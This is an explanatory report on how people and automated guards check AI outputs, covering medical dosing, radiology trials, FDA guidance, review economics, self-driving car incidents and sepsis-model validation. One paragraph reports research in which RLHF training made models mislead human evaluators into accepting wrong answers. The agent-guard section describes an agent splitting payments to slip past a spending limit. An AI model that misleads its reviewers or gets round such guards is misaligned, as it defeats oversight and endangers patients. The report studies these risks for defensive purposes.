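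Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. The education experts changed 21 per cent of their own ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error, compared with 17 per cent when it was correct. A hospital that measures its reviewers should therefore count the doses they correct, not the doses they say they doubted.

Randomised trials measure how wrong advice affects a professional's decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions and the other suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, and the group with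 the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The comparison includes physicians who never consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration in novice medical students* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 111 students. Misleading AI explanations lowered their accuracy, and correct ones did not raise it significantly above that of students who saw no explanation.

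### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A nurse may give a wrong dose because the model suggested it, or a pharmacist may overlook a failing kidney because no alert appeared.

The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced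 radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so the difference partly reflects how much the correct suggestions helped. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, but rarer errors aren't necessarily easier to catch, since a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct outputs has less reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

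*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (probably meaning ten times the odds) and incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without it. An organisation can't remove this bias by telling staff to trust the system less, because they would then also reject more of its correct advice, so staff need a way to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

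Training can make wrong answers harder for human reviewers to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewards answers people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems, although the models had become no better at either task. The training was not intended to make the models misleading. Zhu and colleagues later saw a change in the same direction in one model's justifications, but their judges were small language models rather than people. Developers have changed their training since 2024, so Wen's figures are better evidence that the effect can happen than of its size in current models.

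### The FDA's test of independent review

US law regulates some medical software less partly because professionals can check its recommendations. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as test results and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decisions about care. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

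The agency explains how it reads these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the information it needs as input, and how staff should obtain it;
- a plain-language account of how it was developed and validated, with the results of clinical studies;
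- the relevant facts about each patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion even if the developer documents it well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this claim controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and notes that the FDA supports it with a single paper from 2004. The recent trials give the agency better evidence that professionals over-rely on AI, but they did not test whether urgency increases over-reliance.

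The 2026 guidance is more permissive in one respect. As Cooley explains, the 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

The ward's dosing model would probably fail because it gives a nurse a specific instruction to carry out within the hour, which looks like a directive and leaves little time for review. It would have a better chance if it gave a pharmacist a suggested dose the day before, along with the patient's weight, the kidney result and its date, and the relevant line of the drug's label.

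The evidence on whether professionals review the basis for an AI output is discouraging. The radiologists had the mammogram, which was enough to reject a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. (Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, but the radiologists' behaviour is still relevant.) The clinicians in Bedi's study had the source document beside them and missed about half of the omissions. Reviewers need access to the evidence, but these results show that access alone doesn't ensure they catch errors.

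The legal criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but a developer can meet the criterion without measuring how many wrong recommendations users catch. A hospital shouldn't treat a product's exemption as evidence that its staff will catch wrong recommendations.

### What checking costs

Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 AI outputs a day and a person needs four minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 67 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day, the organisation needs 12 reviewers.

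*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of automation and verification. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check, called the *measurability gap*, therefore keeps widening.

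At $60 an hour, a four-minute check costs $4. If the AI's cost per output falls from 40 cents to 4 cents, the total falls only 8 per cent, from $4.40 to $4.04, and checking then accounts for 99 per cent of it. The manager can save far more by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues argue that skipping it becomes rational for the organisation because others bear much of the risk. They place tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a "runaway risk zone".

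They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink, because people become experts partly by doing routine work that AI is taking over. The mammogram experiment suggests why this would matter, since the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions.

This account is theoretical, and its main assumption doesn't hold for every kind of check. Lean's kernel checks proofs faster as computers improve, and a program can look up a million case numbers for very little money. The theory fits best where a person has to read and judge. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to hand this job to AI too, and warn that shared blind spots would then produce false confidence. That warning is fair for a poorly tested AI judge, but it doesn't apply to mechanical checks.

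Studies of patient messages suggest that reading and correcting AI drafts can add to clinicians' work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, which added to the review burden. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations in which AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. The drafts were too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch.

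Producing fewer outputs or making each one quicker to check would reduce the review load. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, points out that review is sustainable only while the effort per item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the reviewers' capacity. Ma proposes that scientists publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside each paper, because every reader now has to reconstruct that structure from the prose. On the ward, each dose line could similarly come with its evidence. If that cuts the check from four minutes to two, the daily review falls from 67 hours to 33.

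### Verification debt

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines *verification debt* as the validation work still outstanding before anyone can properly rely on a contribution. Staff build up this debt when they rely on outputs they have not checked, even if all the outputs are correct, because they still lack a basis for relying on them.

Verification debt starts when a researcher designs an experiment around an AI's unchecked suggestion. Each further step then makes a possible error more serious and harder to trace. A researcher can leave a suggestion unchecked for months without any debt, as long as everyone treats it as a suggestion.

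An organisation with ten hours of review time a day can check 150 of its 1,000 daily outputs, at four minutes each. If staff also use the other 850 unchecked, the review backlog grows by about 57 hours a day, or 283 hours in a five-day week.

Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that nobody can verify everything. They suggest *decision gates*, points where work stops until people have checked the claims that the next step depends on, or a named person has explicitly accepted leaving some of them unchecked. This suits research, where a team can usually go back and correct a claim. It works less well on a ward, because checking a dose after the nurse has given it cannot undo an error, though it can prevent the next one. The gate therefore has to come before any irreversible action.

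### How to spend ten hours

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 daily outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer who spends four minutes on each output catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones they check, which is generous given the experiments above. Suppose also that the organisation scores each output for risk, perhaps with an AI checker. The 150 outputs with the highest scores include 30 of the 50 wrong ones, and the top 120 include 27.

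| Plan | Outputs read | Hours | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 67 | 40 | 10 |
| Random sample | 150 | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| Highest risk | 150 | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| 120 highest risk and 30 at random from the rest | 150 | 10 | 22 | 28 |

Full review catches the most wrong outputs but needs nearly seven times the staff. If the reviewers performed like the education experts, it would catch 22 wrong outputs, miss 28 and reject 95 correct ones.

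A manager might try to review all 1,000 outputs in ten hours by allowing 36 seconds for each. That would beat the highest-risk plan only if reviewers still caught more than 48 per cent of the errors at that speed. It would also record a person's approval for every output, making the checking look much more thorough than it was.

Random sampling catches few errors, but it is the only one of the first three plans that can estimate the overall error rate at low cost. Reviewing the highest-risk outputs cannot do that, and it is dangerous because if the risk score ignores kidney function, reviewers may never see the errors caused by that omission.

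Under the mixed plan, reviewers catch two fewer wrong outputs a day but learn what kinds of errors occur among the outputs that the score ranks lower. In 20 days, they would read 600 of these lower-ranked outputs and find about 13 wrong ones, or 2.1 per cent. Dividing by their catch rate of 80 per cent gives a true error rate of about 2.6 per cent, or 23 wrong outputs among the 880 ranked lower each day. If the 13 have something in common, the organisation can use it to correct the score.

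Likelihood of error shouldn't be the only basis for choosing which outputs people review. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a priority score for checking scientific claims. They multiply the reviewer's fit for the task, the claim's uncertainty, its importance, how neglected it is, the reviewer's independence and how much the check would add, then divide by the expected cost. They present the score as a starting point and have not tested it.

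A hospital could use a simpler version that multiplies the chance that the output is wrong by the harm if it is and by the chance that the reviewer would notice, then divides by the minutes needed. A line for a dangerous drug might have a 2 per cent chance of error, a harm of 100 on some agreed scale, a 90 per cent chance of detection and a two-minute check, which gives a score of 0.9. A line for a mild drug might have a 20 per cent chance of error, a harm of 1, the same chance of detection and a four-minute check, which gives 0.045. The pharmacist should read the dangerous drug's line first, although the mild drug's line is ten times as likely to be wrong.

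### Changing the reviewer's task

Some changes to the task itself may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three models from different families and shown with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

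The result is promising, but other AI models set the warning lights, so an error they all shared would get a green light. In addition, half of the cases contained errors, and if errors were much rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

Reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see anyone else's. Zong and Zhang recommend this because experiments in other fields found that seeing other people's judgements can change an assessment without making it more accurate. A pharmacist who works out the dose before seeing the model's does so without being influenced by it. This takes longer than reading a suggestion, so the hospital might reserve it for the most dangerous drugs and for its random sample.

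Reviewers may catch more omissions if they answer many narrow questions instead of one broad one. *LLM Judges* tested this on AI reviewers. When asked to score a whole note, even the best of them could hardly tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one. They did much better with a method that first listed the important facts from the consultation, without looking at the note, and then asked whether each was present. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement and the yes-or-no questions for the rest. Still, a version with few false alarms caught only about a fifth of the notes with an omission. The study didn't test the method on people, but a checklist of four required facts is easy to try on the ward.

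### Planting known errors

All of these plans depend on the reviewers' catch rate, so the organisation has to measure it. It can do this directly by mixing outputs with known errors into the normal work. If a pharmacist catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent. The pharmacist should also review correct outputs without knowing which are which, so that the test measures false rejections too. On a live ward, a separate program must remove every planted dose before it can reach a nurse.

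Errors planted to test reviewers should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Without deletions, the test would have shown the reviewers together catching every error. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

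Removing a fact from a text is harder than it sounds, because the fact often remains elsewhere in it. In *LLM Judges*, 44 per cent of attempts to completely remove a fact failed verification.

People must also agree beforehand on what counts as an error. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether planted errors in medical answers would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and agreed on only 69.2 per cent of 117 cases. Most disagreements were about four types of error, such as overconfidence and made-up evidence. Without those types, agreement rose to 84 per cent.

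Review instructions can greatly affect how many errors reviewers confirm. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a panel of AI models to audit notes from three commercial AI scribes. When they changed only the instructions, keeping the model and evidence the same, the share of suspected errors that the panel confirmed went from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent. A hospital that changes its definition of an error halfway through the year can't compare its reviewers' results from before and after the change.

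### Comparing two reviewers

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Another method uses only real errors, by having two people review the same outputs separately. For example, the first might find 20 errors and the second 15, with 10 found by both.

The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 15 errors are half of the total, the total is 30. In general,

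estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Between them the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unfound. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard formula for its uncertainty gives a range of up to about 36 errors in total, so between 0 and 11 could remain unfound. Someone also has to confirm that the findings are real, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises inflate the estimate.

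The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find an error the first found than one the first missed. This often fails because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the outputs also contain 20 omissions that neither reviewer can detect. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, and the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 50 and 25 errors remain. The estimate is also too low if the reviewers talk to each other, read the same misleading AI explanation or use the same AI model. The last is a real possibility. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

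The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on arithmetic and the other on citations, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all the errors.

Planted errors can partly test whether two reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose both check the same 40 planted errors, and the first misses 12 and the second 16. If their misses were independent, about 5 errors (40 × 0.3 × 0.4) would get past both reviewers. If 10 get past both, the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and the hospital should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum.

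## Guarding and monitoring a system in operation

A pharmacist can spend four minutes on a dose, but a self-driving car may have only a second or two to avoid a collision. A system that acts this fast needs an automatic check on every action. Engineers call this *runtime verification*, and the component that does it a *guard*. On the ward, the guard is the program that blocks doses outside the label's range. A guard covers only the hazards its designers thought of, so the organisation also has to monitor how the whole system performs over months and years.

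### How a guard works

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft, flown by AI, that must stay inside a permitted area of airspace. Its guard could work as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as holding the present heading.
2. The guard reads the aircraft's position and speed from a conventional navigation system and works out where the action would take it.
3. The guard compares the result with a safety rule, here that the aircraft must always have room to turn back before the boundary.
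4. If the action satisfies the rule, the guard lets it through. If it doesn't, a conventional guidance system takes over as the *fallback* and turns the aircraft round.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second, needs 60 metres to turn, and has a navigation error of up to 5 metres. If the guard checks once a second, the aircraft can travel 20 metres between checks. The fallback therefore has to take over when the aircraft comes within 60 + 5 + 20 = 85 metres of the boundary. A strong tailwind would require a larger margin.

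Neither the guard nor the fallback uses AI, so engineers can verify both by conventional methods. If they work, the aircraft stays inside the area however badly the AI flies. It could still hit a hill inside the area, because the rule covers only the boundary.

Sometimes changing the task makes such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians.

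### Guards that depend on AI perception

On an ordinary road, a guard needs a *domain model* of how things move, including how far a car travels while braking, and a *local model* of what is around the car at this moment. People can write down the domain model and check it. For the local model, the aircraft's guard needs only a position, but the car's guard needs to know where every nearby pedestrian is and where each is heading. Cars work this out with AI, using cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light. A guard that uses the same local model can't protect a pedestrian the AI has missed, even if the guard's arithmetic is formally verified.

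A simpler guard could brake when radar detects something solid ahead, without identifying what it is. It is easier to verify but covers fewer kinds of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are collisions with something ahead. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

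### The 2018 Uber collision

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
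| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's emergency function relied on the same predictions and did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

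Braking could have prevented the collision if the software had correctly predicted her path by 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then just under 50 metres from her, and under the software's limits on braking it could have stopped in about 42 metres.

There were two other safeguards. A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands.

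Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The simulation still suggests how much a guard with its own sensors might have helped.

### Missed hazards and needless interventions

When Uber's software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. According to the NTSB, Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, if the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. Uber changed this after the crash, so that the car would brake as hard as the software allowed even if braking would only make the impact less severe.

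False alarms are a problem even when they are rare. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported in October 2025 that Waymo's driverless taxis were covering about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a guard that braked needlessly once every 10,000 miles would cause about 200 emergency stops a week, each of which could lead to a rear-end collision. A less sensitive guard would cause fewer needless stops but miss more real hazards.

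Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it goes outside them. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

In a car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats every unidentified object as solid could change lanes much earlier. This layer can use AI because the safety argument doesn't depend on the layer. But engineers have to design the layers together, or the emergency system will keep interrupting safe manoeuvres until somebody switches it off.

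### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback has to bring the system to a safe state, and for a train that usually means stopping. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its guard must also make sure the aircraft always has enough power to reach a landing place. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in front of a fire engine puts other people at risk. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

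The safe state depends on the situation, and the guard has to act while the system can still reach that state. If a car's fallback is to pull over, the guard must act before the car enters a stretch of road with no shoulder. In a hospital, withholding a doubtful dose is safe for some drugs and dangerous for others. When the guard blocks a dose, it should alert a pharmacist, with a deadline that depends on the drug.

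Operators can also keep a system out of situations it handles badly. In 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because the software might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the cars' maps while it was still developing a remedy.

### Guards for software agents

Suppose the hospital lets an AI agent order supplies. A conventional program between the agent and the payment system could reject any payment that exceeds $500 or goes to an unapproved supplier. This guard needs no AI, because the amount and the supplier are exact entries in a form. But the agent could still spend $5,000 in ten payments of $500, so the guard also needs a daily limit.

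The guard can enforce a daily limit of $2,000 only if the agent has no other way to pay, so the hospital should give the payment password to the guard and not to the agent. Even with the limit, the agent could still make bad purchases, such as $2,000 worth of the wrong gloves every day.

The guard can hold irreversible actions until a person approves them. If the agent asks to delete duplicate patient files, the guard should show the reviewer the files themselves. An agent that has mistaken two patients for one will describe their files as duplicates, and a reviewer who sees only that description can't catch the mistake. Reviewers will also pay less attention if they have to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day. A better solution is to move the files to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, so that the action can be reversed.

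Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the guard stops the agent after it cancels an order with one supplier but before it places one with another, the ward may run out of gloves. The guard could avoid this by checking the whole plan before the first step, or by using a fallback that restores the cancelled order.

### Safety performance indicators

A guard intervenes when an action would break a critical rule, such as a rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian. The same technology can check less critical claims, for example that the car always stays at least a metre from pedestrians. Passing at 80 centimetres hurts nobody, but it suggests that something is wrong. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement of this kind with a threshold, tied to a claim in the *assurance case*, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. If one car keeps crossing the threshold,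 it may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument may be at fault.

On the ward, the assurance case might include the claims that the model proposes a dose outside the label's range in at most 1 per cent of lines, and that the blocking program misses at most 5 per cent of those. If both hold, at most 1 line in 2,000 reaches a nurse with such a dose, which is half the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000. At those rates, the program should block about 13 of the 1,400 lines each week.

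Suppose it blocks 40 one week. The staff first check whether the blocks were right, since a fault in the program could also explain them. If the blocks were right, the model is now wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and about 1.5 lines in 1,000 may be reaching nurses with a wrong dose. The hospital has to revise the argument even if no patient has been harmed. It could go back to the previous version of the model, improve the blocking program, or have pharmacists check every line until it has new evidence.

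Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others only remove the grounds for believing it. The 40 blocks show that the claim about the model's 1 per cent is false. They also remove the grounds for the claim about what reaches nurses, though that claim might still be true.

Airlines and aircraft makers have long reported and investigated incidents to find faults before they cause a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But someone still has to check whether each repair worked.

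In the autumn of 2025, NHTSA learned that a Waymo car had driven past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had covered over 100 million miles by then, so the agency inferred there had probably been other such incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus could start moving again before the bus pulled in its stop arm or turned off its lights.

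Waymo updated the software in every car, but the incidents continued. Education Week (2026) reports that school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, which Waymo didn't control, recorded further violations after the recall. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Additional driving and closer attention could explain part of that, so the update may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

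### Monitoring medical AI

Medical AI often reaches patients with no published plan for this kind of follow-up. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of the documents for 692 FDA-approved AI devices. Only 62 devices (9.0 per cent) had documents that included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which would track the device's performance after release. Manufacturers and hospitals may do some monitoring that these documents don't mention. Still, Konrad and colleagues rate monitoring as the weakest part of the US system for medical AI.

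Dolin and colleagues (2025) argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for AI-based digital health. Such monitoring requires knowing how often it will raise a false alarm and how quickly it will detect a real decline in performance.

Suppose an AI model misreads 5 per cent of scans when a hospital starts using it. A radiologist rechecks 100 randomly chosen scans each week, and the hospital investigates if the number of errors reaches a threshold.

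| Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to detect a doubling of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | About 2 weeks |
| 14 | 2% | About 8 weeks |

A hospital that looks at the numbers each week and investigates when they seem high is also using a threshold, but doesn't know what it is. Checking more scans or using a test that adds up the evidence from week to week would improve both figures.

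The radiologist's recheck is only a proxy for the correct diagnosis, because the radiologist and the model may miss the same small tumour. The hospital may learn the right answer only when the patient falls ill. If that typically takes a year and an update in January makes the model worse, the hospital will have used the worse version for a year before most of the evidence arrives.

Operators never learn whether some of a model's outputs were correct. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients, and biopsies find cancer in 30 of them. The hospital knows that 20 of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't know how many of the other 950 patients have cancer, because they had no biopsy. Following up a random sample of them can easily miss the cancers. If five of the 950 have cancer, a sample of 100 has only a 43 per cent chance of including at least one.

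Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was right. If the model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the nurses prevent it, the record shows a warning with no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm.

Hospitals can get faster but less direct signals from the model's inputs and outputs. If the share of scans the model flags jumps from 5 to 9 per cent in a week, the cause could be a change in the model, the scanner or the patients. The jump is therefore a reason to check more scans, but it doesn't show that the readings have got worse.

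### Driverless vehicles in 2026

Driverless cars are easier to monitor, because a serious crash is usually obvious at once. US operators must report crashes, including minor ones, to NHTSA. Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers, and by June 2026 it had data for 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
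| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

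Waymo did the analysis itself but publishes the data so that others can repeat it. One questionable step is that Waymo raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes never reported to the police, using a national estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. The conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because without it the human rate falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 to 74 per cent.

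The figure for serious injuries implies three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance matters, but even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had nine, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent. The count may also be too low, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

The benchmark is an average over human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The mileage also combines several years of software versions, and the current one could be better or worse than the average. The figures don't establish how often the cars are involved in deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that the death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

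The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, but they exclude freeways. On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways. The state cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one by three cars on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt there and nothing was hit. It then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

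Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways and counts only collisions, so it could not have provided early warning of vehicles entering closed lanes. A safety performance indicator that counted every such entry could have provided that warning.

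## Moving a checked system to a new setting

A hospital takes a risk when it moves an AI system to a new department or buys one that another hospital has checked, as Waymo did when it took its cars from city streets onto freeways. Whether the original test results also hold in the new setting depends on its patients, staff, equipment and checkers, and on how much has changed since the tests.

### The same checker with more errors to catch

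Suppose the dosing model has done well on the general wards and the hospital wants to use it in the kidney unit. The model gets 3 per cent of dose lines wrong for patients with healthy kidneys and 23 per cent wrong for patients with failing kidneys. On the general wards, one patient in ten has failing kidneys, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5 per cent. In the kidney unit, 85 per cent of patients have failing kidneys, so the rate is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 23 = 20 per cent.

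In both places, the checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong lines and rejects 2 per cent of right ones. The table applies the formula for residual error to 10,000 lines from each place.

| | General wards | Kidney unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines from the model | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrong lines the checker accepts | 50 | 200 |
| Right lines the checker accepts | 9,310 | 7,840 |
| Share of accepted lines that are wrong | 0.53% | 2.5% |
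| Lines the checker rejects | 640 | 1,960 |
| Share of rejections that are false alarms | 30% | 8% |

An accepted line is nearly five times as likely to be wrong in the kidney unit, although the model behaves exactly as before on each kind of patient and the checker's rates are the same. Staff may think the checker has improved, because they see the rejections but not the missed errors, and 92 per cent of rejections are justified in the kidney unit, compared with 70 per cent on the wards. To bring the residual error rate back to 0.53 per cent, the checker would have to accept only 2.1 per cent of wrong lines.

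### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

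*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18 per cent, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could help most, but they were only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

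The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers attribute the gap to how sepsis cases were defined and timed. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

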